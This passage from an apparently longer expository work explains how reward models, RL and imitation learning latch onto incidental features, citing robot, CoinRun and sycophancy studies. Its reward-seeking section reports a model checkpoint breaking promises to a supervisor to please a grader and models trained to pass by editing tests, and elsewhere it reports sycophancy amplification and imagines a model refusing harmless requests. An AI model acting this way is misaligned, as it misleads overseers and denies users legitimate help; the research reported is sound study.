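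Using formality makes the model more accurate on the training data. If the reading errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, an assistant that went only by its own reading of urgency would pick the urgent request 84% of the time. Going by formality alone would get 90%, and the best combination of the two gets 93%. Any method that predicts the approver's choices as well as possible will therefore use formality. But if formality later stops tracking urgency altogether, the combination is right only 72% of the time, which is worse than the assistant's imperfect reading of urgency alone.

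The table relies on the straight-line approximation. Its ratios are right when the approver is very noisy, because the score gaps then stay small and all the weights shrink in proportion. With a flawless approver and bell-curve errors, the exact loss gives urgency more weight relative to formality than the table does. Formality gets 0.40 times urgency's weight at a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.80 in the table, and 1.10 times at a variance of 1, compared with 2.22. At a variance of 1, the informal urgent request still loses slightly more often than it wins. If the approver is flawless and the reading is perfect, urgency's weight keeps growing while formality's levels off above zero, so formality's share of the weight vanishes but it can still decide a near-tie.

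Moya and colleagues built this kind of difference in noise into their neural-network test. The relevant features were measures of a hidden quality score with noise of standard deviation 1.0, while a shortcut feature measured the same score with noise of only 0.15. The network relied on the shortcut, as the calculation would predict.

A reward model's scores can correlate with an incidental feature without the model being at fault. Yang and colleagues say that the reward should ideally be statistically independent of incidental features. Taken literally, that is too strict. Formal requests in this archive tend to be more urgent, so an assistant that weighed only urgency would still give them higher scores on average. The requirement should be that changing the wording alone doesn't change the score, which is how Yang and colleagues explain it in words.

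### Penalties, short training and features that never separate

Even if the model reads each request perfectly, training can put weight on formality. Developers often add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to stop a model from fitting quirks of its data. Squaring penalises one large weight more than two moderate weights with the same total, so the penalty tends to spread credit over features that help predict the same choices. In the relief example, a penalty of 0.2 gives urgency a weight of 0.70 and formality a weight of 0.20. A request that is one unit more urgent still beats one that is one unit more formal, but the more formal request wins once the urgency gap falls below about 0.29.

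Bombari and Mondelli worked out how much a ridge penalty makes a model rely on a spurious feature when there are many features and many examples. They also proved that at the penalty that gives the best results on new cases from the same source, this reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-back cases will therefore tend to choose one that produces some reliance on the spurious feature. They found a similar effect without an explicit penalty in a simple kind of neural network, where having many parameters acts like extra regularization.

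Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. In the relief example, the formality weight peaks early and fades slowly, so a short training run can end while the weight is still substantial.

If urgency and formality agree in every pair, the data cannot separate them. The equations reduce to *u* + *f* = 1, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between fit equally well. Theorem 4.1 excludes this case because it requires a unique solution. Ordinary gradient training that starts from zero always changes both weights by the same amount here, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. In one of Moya and colleagues' reward-model demonstrations, the incidental feature likewise takes the same value as one of the relevant features in all five items, so no comparison between items could show which of the two features the approver cared about.

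### What more data can and cannot change

Theorem 5.3 bounds the part of the deployment error that more data can remove. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. The part of the error that comes from the change in circumstances doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

That part matters for formality only if the weight on formality would be nonzero with unlimited data, which depends on the conditions above. In the relief example with perfect reading, more data helps, because a small sample leaves some weight on formality by chance and a larger one removes it. With reading errors of variance 0.36, a million more pairs from the same archive would only estimate the weights (0.50, 0.40) more precisely. Changing the mix of pairs has a larger effect (see the 75% and 99% rows of the table).

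The damage also depends on how much formality's average lead changes with circumstances. It is roughly proportional to that change times the formality weight. A weight of 0.4 does as much harm when the lead drops from 0.8 to zero as a weight of 0.2 does when the lead reverses from 0.8 to −0.8.

Real preference models seem to rely on incidental features more than people's verdicts justify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness, and found that they had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. They were therefore not merely copying the tastes of the people they were compared with, but these figures don't show whether misreading, penalties or unrepresentative training data contributed most to the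 difference.

### Easy features first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Most of the research is on classifiers, often of images, but the same math applies to learning from comparisons.

In a linear model, a feature can be easy to learn just because the model represents it with bigger numbers. If urgency and formality always agree, as before, but formality varies on twice the scale, the equation becomes *u* + 2*f* = 1, and the smallest-norm solution is (0.2, 0.4). Formality's weight of 0.4 is multiplied by its doubled scale, so it supplies 0.8 of the preferred request's lead, while urgency supplies 0.2. Each feature's share of the credit is proportional to the square of its scale.

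*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to win in a toy model with one feature of each kind. If *c* and *s* are the sizes of the core and spurious features, and α is the share of cases in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the condition is

$$s\,(2\alpha - 1) > c$$

This is also the condition for the first update to put more weight on the spurious feature. In the relief example, α is 0.9, so formality would have to be more than 1.25 times as large as urgency. In experiments on synthetic data, the learned behaviour switched where the condition predicts. As the paper acknowledges, the condition combines the strength of the feature with the imbalance of the data, so a strong cue with many exceptions can satisfy it as easily as a weaker cue with few.

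Real features take many numbers to describe. Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of such a feature by how much it varies along the direction in which it varies most. A plain blue background is simple by this measure. Formality plausibly is too, since it tends to shift a whole message in the same way. Urgency might be less simple, because it could appear as a broken pump in one message and a missing child in another.

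The bias toward dominant features can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, with Muon, a newer one that learns features more evenly. Both were trained on handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicted the label in training but not elsewhere. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the dominant feature, the digit's shape. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on it instead, and Muon did better. Two developers with identical verdicts could therefore train models that weight formality differently if they chose different algorithms.

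Simplicity bias also complicates the claim about more data, because Moya and colleagues' theory holds the features fixed, while a real network can learn to read urgency better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For example, someone sending all the approver's verdicts to a person who already has the requests would first describe a rule, then use extra bits to correct its mistakes. A simpler rule takes fewer bits to describe but needs more corrections, and the total length of the corrections grows with the number of cases.

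Suppose, using invented numbers, that the formality rule takes 100 bits to describe and the urgency rule takes 5,000. If the formality rule picks the wrong request in 10% of pairs, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per pair, while the urgency rule needs no corrections. The formality rule then gives the shorter total description until there are about 10,400 pairs, after which the urgency rule does. If the formality rule is wrong in only 1% of pairs, the change happens at about 61,000 pairs. On this account, more data from the same archive can lead a model to abandon a shortcut, provided that the model can learn the better rule and the archive contains exceptions to the shortcut.

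The same reasoning sets an upper limit. When the relevant features leave some verdicts unexplained, a model with enough data benefits from learning complicated cues specific to the data's source. Marty and colleagues tested both limits with handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. As the amount of data grew, neural networks switched between kinds of features in the order the theory predicted. A relief assistant with enough data might likewise learn to recognise each referral office's letterhead and how urgent that office's cases usually are, which would improve its predictions for those offices but not for an office it had never seen.

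## How reinforcement learning spreads one verdict over a whole decision

Reward models and DPO learn from existing answers, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new ones. This adds another way for the model to learn incidental features, because one score applies to everything in an answer. Even a score that depends only on relevant features can reinforce an incidental one, such as an apology, if it appears in an answer that scores well.

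### One score for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. For any token it picked, one can calculate a gradient, the change to the model's internal numbers that would raise that token's probability fastest. The standard training update, the policy gradient, adds up these gradients after multiplying each by a measure of how well the whole answer did:

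$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

θ stands for all the model's internal numbers, *x* is the prompt, and *y* with the subscripts *i* and *t* is token *t* of answer *i*. The function π gives the model's probability for that token after everything before it. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better answer *i* did than expected. It has no subscript *t*, so every token in an answer gets the same multiplier. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that preamble and filler get as much reinforcement as the one step that made the answer succeed.

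Algorithms differ in how they calculate the advantage. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score partway through an answer, so its credit can vary from token to token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now widely used, has no critic. It compares several answers to the same prompt, using a formula that *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives as

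$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where *R* is an answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose a user asks for help forging a prescription, and the model writes four answers. Two refuse, and the grader (the person or program that scores the answers) gives each a reward of 1. The other two help, and each gets 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both refusals open with an apology. One of the answers that help also opens with "I'm sorry to hear you're in pain", then explains how to forge the form. The apology gets +1 twice and −1 once, a net push of +1, although the grader ignored it.

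The fourth answer doesn't change that total. If the model currently apologizes with probability *p*, an answer with an apology moves the log-odds of apologizing by its advantage times (1 − *p*), and an answer without one moves them by its advantage times −*p*. The four contributions are (1 − *p*), (1 − *p*), −(1 − *p*) and +*p*, which add up to 1 for any value of *p*.

### When the pushes cancel

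A push from one group could easily be luck, but chance pushes mostly cancel over many groups, while a consistent tendency adds up. If apologies had nothing to do with approval, a group with two approved answers and three apologies would push apologies up half the time and down half the time. After 10,000 such groups, the numbers of upward and downward pushes would typically differ by about 100. If apologies went with approval slightly more often, so that 60% of the pushes were upward, upward pushes would outnumber downward ones by about 2,000. Both figures ignore how the model changes along the way.

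*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule for which features become more common in training. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but the rule applies to any feature. Under weak optimization, a feature's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers to a prompt. A yes-or-no feature therefore becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. This comparison doesn't hold the rest of the answer fixed, so a feature can spread even if the reward gives it no weight.

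For example, suppose the starting model answers the forgery request in these proportions:

| | Opens with an apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 45% | 5% |
| Helps | 5% | 45% |

The grader approves only refusals. In Shapira and colleagues' ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of every equally rewarded answer by the same factor, so the share of refusals that include an apology stays at nine in ten. Under strong optimization the model refuses nearly every time, which raises the share of all its answers that include an apology from 50% to 90%.

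Further training won't undo this. When the model declines every time, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and, as Mishra and colleagues note, the prompt contributes nothing more to learning. In the relief example, formality also gained credit early on, but it lost that credit on the exceptions because the fit was adjusted to predict each verdict. Here the exceptions are refusals without an apology, and they score no better than refusals with one.

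A model can also lose a habit that the reward ignores. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a grader that accepted a correct final answer whether or not it was boxed. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter grader prevented this without lowering accuracy.

An apology before a justified refusal does little harm, but the habit could spread to harmless requests. In the table, 90% of the answers that open with an apology end in a refusal, so a model that apologized to everyone might also refuse people it should help.

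Habits do spread this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user chose it, using a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that training on the models' own answers reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 still had the habit, though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

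OpenAI concluded that it had been rewarding creature metaphors. But the answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so OpenAI's comparison can't show whether the words themselves raised the reward. By Shapira and colleagues' rule, the words would have become more common in either case.

### Which step, and which property

Credit assignment in reinforcement learning usually means assigning credit across time, which involves working out which step of a long answer or task led to the result. Incidental features raise the different problem of assigning credit across features, which involves working out which property of a step mattered. Suppose a relief assistant checks the weather, opens two requests and answers one first. Perfect credit assignment across time would identify the choice of request as the step that earned approval. It wouldn't show whether the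 request was the right choice because it was urgent or because it was formal, since the assistant chose both in one action.

The two problems overlap when a feature is confined to one part of the text. An opening apology occupies only a few tokens, so assigning credit across time could in principle remove its share of the credit. Formal wording is harder to isolate this way because it runs through the whole answer, and holding back from action may leave no tokens to single out.

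*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to assign credit better across time. A reward model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token when it produces the score. The method splits the score among the tokens in proportion to these weights, so the language model gets some reward at every token instead of all of it at the end. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the method matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps.

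Chan and colleagues also proved that a model that is optimal for the redistributed reward is optimal for the original one. In the version that keeps the total constant, this is because the shares add up to the original score, so the ranking of complete answers stays the same. If a reward model gives an extra 0.4 to formal answers, they still get an extra 0.4 after the split. Redistribution can therefore speed up learning, but it can't correct a reward model that gives high scores for the wrong feature. They warn that more effective optimization might worsen over-fitting to the reward model's faults, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

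Some of the benefit may come simply from spreading the score, rather than from identifying the important words. In a dialogue task, spreading the score evenly over all tokens gave an average reward of 6.44 during training, compared with 6.55 for attention-based shares and 5.78 for a single reward at the end. In the film review task, however, spreading the score evenly did worse than a single reward.

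### Credit in long agent tasks

Assigning credit across time has become a bigger problem as developers train models to act as agents, which search, run programs and use other tools over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. Agent tasks typically run for 10 to over 100 turns and can exceed 100,000 tokens. If an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later turns as much as the bad call.

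One remedy is to compare what the agent did in the same situation across attempts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) gives the example of a shopping site, where the agent reaches the same page several times and clicks the first item, the second item or the next page. Comparing how those attempts turned out gives each click its own advantage. But with few attempts, a rare action that happened to come before a success can get far too much credit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, found that this made training unstable, and they shrink estimates that rest on few cases.

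*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite the earlier turns it thinks mattered. Cited turns in successful attempts get extra credit. This credit increases if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, but the turn loses it if failed attempts also cite a similar turn. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests answering difficult questions by searching documents, the method beat the strongest competing methods by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one.

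That comparison comes close to testing for bystanders, but it removes only the bonus. A turn cited in two successes and one failure, as the apology was, would keep its ordinary credit of +1, +1 and −1, which is still a net push of +1.

Another approach estimates the chance of success before and after each step by letting the model finish the task several times from each point. A step's credit is the change in that chance. In the forgery table, the chance of approval is 50% at the start, 90% after an apology, and 100% once the model declines. The apology would get +0.4 and the refusal only +0.1. The estimate is accurate, because apologizing does make this model more likely to decline. But the grader approved the refusal, and the apology raised the chance of approval only because the model already tended to decline after apologizing.

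This approach also takes a lot of computation. When Singh and colleagues used it on a small model, it scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the extra completions made up 91% of the text the model generated. With the same amount of generated text, plain GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50 and scored 14.3 points higher, and with equal training time it scored 7.8 points higher. These were mathematics problems with short answers, so the results could differ for long agent tasks.

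Records of past attempts sometimes can't show even whether an action helped or hurt. In a simplified version of Zhang's proof, an agent phones the depot on half of all days and emails on the rest, and every delivery arrives. The agent's choice depends on a condition that the records leave out. Perhaps emailing would have failed on the phone days, or phoning would have failed on the email days. The records would be identical either way, but always phoning would be better than always emailing in the first case and worse in the second.

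### How optimization enlarges a small weight

So far the grader has mostly ignored the incidental feature. If the reward gives it even a little weight, optimization can turn that into a strong habit. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the ideal result of RLHF, with its usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and *k* is the strength of optimization, which is larger when the penalty is smaller. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 for formal wording. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that matches an approver who picks the formal answer 52.5% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, a bias that few audits would notice. If the starting model writes formally half the time, whatever the other merits of its answer, then it will write formally 73% of the time at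 *k* = 10 and more than 99% of the time at *k* = 50.

Formality also comes in degrees. If its level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this formula raises the average by *k* times the weight. At *k* = 50 and a weight of 0.1, the typical answer would be five standard deviations more formal. Approvers would hardly ever have judged such answers, so the reward model's scores for them would be unreliable. The relevant features, by contrast, may have little room to improve, for example if the assistant already picks the most urgent request.

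Selecting among a model's answers can also favor incidental features, without further training. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers are equally good in every relevant way and each has a 50% chance of being formal, the program will keep a formal one 94% of the time, even if formality adds only slightly to the score.

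Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so optimization strengthened whichever tendency the reward already favoured.

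Average scores can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose answers without an apology always score 1, while answers with one score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the tenth time. Apologetic answers have the lower average, 0.3, so weak optimization makes them rarer. But at *k* = 2, optimization favors the few that score 3 so heavily that the odds of an apology are more than five times what they were at the start. A developer who tested the model early in training would see apologies becoming less common.

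### When the feature is approval itself

All approved decisions share at least one feature, the grader's approval. A model that did whatever it expected the grader to approve could score as well in training as one that cared about urgency or consent, and could score better where the grader was wrong.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model whose habits merely happen to score well isn't reward-seeking by this definition. In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but stray text indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

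Most cases are harder to spot, because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The documents describe two parties because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties would share it.

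To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it mostly worked but failed to show that the user-pleasing model sided with users over the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while the balance between other parties changed much less. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

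| Promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The 87% shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so the 9% alone does not establish that training had made the model more honest. The 87% was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents.

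Training on a grader that models could cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the tests. After this training, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

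The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

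Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. If a model relies on formality, developers can add informally worded urgent requests to the training data, but they have no similar fix for a model that seeks approval. When the grader approves the good decision, the reward-seeker also makes it and earns the same reward as any other model that does. If the grader rejects the good decision, training pushes every model away from it.

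## Experiments in which the true reason for approval is known

Højmark and colleagues could tell whose preferences a model followed because they had invented those preferences. Other researchers study approval in the same way. They write the rule that decides which behaviour is good, train a model, and then change the circumstances so that incidental features no longer accompany the relevant ones. A model that learned the rule should still behave well. Such a clean check is seldom possible with real approvers, because nobody knows exactly why they approved.

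### Shortcuts that pass ordinary tests

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position rather than appearance.

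At least three rules would have solved the training task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Classifying by position is a shortcut that testing on more pictures from the same source can't reveal. Most people would call shape the right answer, but nothing in the training pictures favours it over the other rules. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned to go by position.

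Shortcuts occur in medical imaging too. One network was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

### More information, worse driving

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. Each action counts as approved, though nobody judges it or gives a reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that an imitator can do worse when it has more information.

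"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets images of only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light is a very good predictor of the driver's next action, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. But when that network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it doesn't start braking when a pedestrian is in the road. The second network has no light to rely on, so it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well.

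A driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite had a similar result. A model given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions held out from training better than a model without it, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The difference in distance is the firmer result because the collision counts varied a lot.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the game Pong, for example, they printed the action as a number in the corner of the screen. With the number visible, the network was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't been trained on, but it scored lower when it played. In the other tasks, too, networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never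 did.

Their remedy starts with a network that can act on any chosen set of features. With *n* features, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 features and therefore 16,384 sets. The researchers trained one network to cover them all:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

*X* is the list of features, and *G* is a mask, a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which blanks out every feature whose mask entry is zero. The network *f* also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a blanked feature from one that happens to equal zero. Training used a new random mask each time. After training, setting the mask makes the network behave as if only the unmasked features were causes.

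The recordings aren't enough to identify the right mask, because the brake light does help predict the recorded actions. So de Haan and colleagues tried out different masks. In one version, the network plays a whole episode with one mask, and the researchers record its total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the total, and later episodes favour masks that include the helpful features, which avoids testing every mask. In the other version, the researchers find the situations in which the masks lead to the most different actions, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the masks that agree with the answers.

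On Hopper and on MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, playing tens of episodes was enough to identify the true causes. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On Pong and one other game, playing episodes worked as well as training a network without the extra number. Asking the expert closed part of the gap on Hopper and MountainCar with far fewer questions than the standard method of querying experts, but it didn't work on the video games.

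An episode's total reward is a single verdict on the whole episode. It was enough to find the causes here because the researchers controlled which features the network used and could see how the reward changed when they removed one. This requires a list of separate features. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed relevant and incidental information, both versions did worse. Text is like these scrambled inputs, since the same words can convey both how urgent and how formal a request is.

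### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Tien and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of learning from comparisons. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a formula for the true reward. To create examples of varied quality, the researchers made an expert controller act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They recorded 324 attempts per task and paired each with every other, which gave 52,326 preference pairs. In the main experiment, a program used the true formula to label each pair without error.

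The reward model was a small neural network that scored each moment of an attempt, and the attempt's total score was the sum of these scores. A label therefore applied to everything the robot did in an attempt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new controller to maximise the learned reward, and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
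|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing controller than for the successful one, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In feeding, for example, the failing controller scored 277 and the successful one 124. The reward models produced these scores even though they had picked the better attempt in well over 90% of new pairs.

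The reaching task shows how both can be true. In the recordings, faster arm movement was associated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect on comparisons between recorded attempts. But reinforcement learning could increase the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, and the resulting robot folded its arm and spun. Tien and colleagues confirmed that the controller spent its time in situations absent from the reward model's training data.

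The feeding robot made a different mistake. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the mouth and the back of the head are in the same direction. The reward model should have learned that a smaller distance is better, but it learned the signed difference. Its score kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, so the controller moved the spoon up to the person's head and even behind it.

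This reward model used a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but used it in the wrong way. Removing the irrelevant inputs helped in the other two tasks but not in this one. The same thing could happen with a moral feature such as caution. If every rejected decision in the training data was too reckless, "more caution is better" and "the right amount of caution is best" would fit the verdicts equally well. A model that learned that more caution is always better might refuse harmless requests.

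### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden features

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model's inputs also included the arm's angles and speed and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors greatly improved the robot's performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs improved only slightly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the benefit.

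Errors and gaps in the labels had a similarly hidden effect. One simulated approver followed the Bradley-Terry formula and so sometimes preferred the worse attempt, which mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Another made no errors but skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Reward models trained on either approver's labels were at least as accurate as one trained on perfect labels, but the robots trained with them performed much worse. A controller may need the skipped comparisons to work its way out of bad behaviour.

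Hiding a relevant feature was even worse. When the reward model was not given the food's location, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had the location. The 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, so results on this task depend a lot on the set-up. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food's location, so the controller did not need this information. But the reward model could not explain the approver's choices without it, and put too much weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint movements.

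The scratching task suggests why some relevant features are hard to learn even when all the information is available. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, moves far enough from the last point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received the measurements needed to judge this, but it failed even with perfect labels, more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Many moral features also combine several conditions. Valid consent, for example, requires that the person understood the request, was free to refuse and did not later withdraw.

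More data helped in some tasks. As the number of pairs grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. The reaching robot's rose only from 4% to 10%, and the scratching robot never got above 1%. In another task, a simulated animal had to run, and the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. The learned reward ranked the wrong controller higher when trained on the smallest dataset, but the right one when trained on the largest. These figures probably understate the benefit of more data, because even the largest dataset came from only 324 attempts.

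Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for entering situations unlike those in the recordings, much as developers penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point. The robot performed even worse, because reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the penalty as well. However, the robot's penalty used another trained network to estimate how unfamiliar a situation was, whereas developers can calculate a language model's drift directly from its probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the penalty works for language models.

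### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In those experiments the learned reward was wrong, but goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The usual example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

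When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged the enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal had not. Langosco and colleagues use this combination to distinguish goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same check to other agents. They played well on levels where the intended goal and the substitute goal agreed. On levels where the two goals differed, they still scored well on the substitute, which training had never rewarded.

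The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the reward is badly specified. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The two faults can be distinguished by the score on the training reward, because a model with a misspecified reward scores well while behaving badly, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly once the coin moves. The spinning robot scored very well on the reward used to train its controller, so that reward was misspecified, but the misspecification arose because the reward model had learned the wrong criterion from correct verdicts.

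Counting successes can make a misgeneralizing agent look better than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without having learned to seek coins.

The agent's critic, the network that predicts future reward, had also learned the wrong thing, but its error differed from that of the network choosing the agent's actions, even though both had learned from the same rewards in the same training run. The critic predicted the most reward beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The other network had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, past the point that the critic rated highest.

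Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. In a maze task, however, a simulated mouse learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. So there is no standard proportion of exceptions for developers to aim for.

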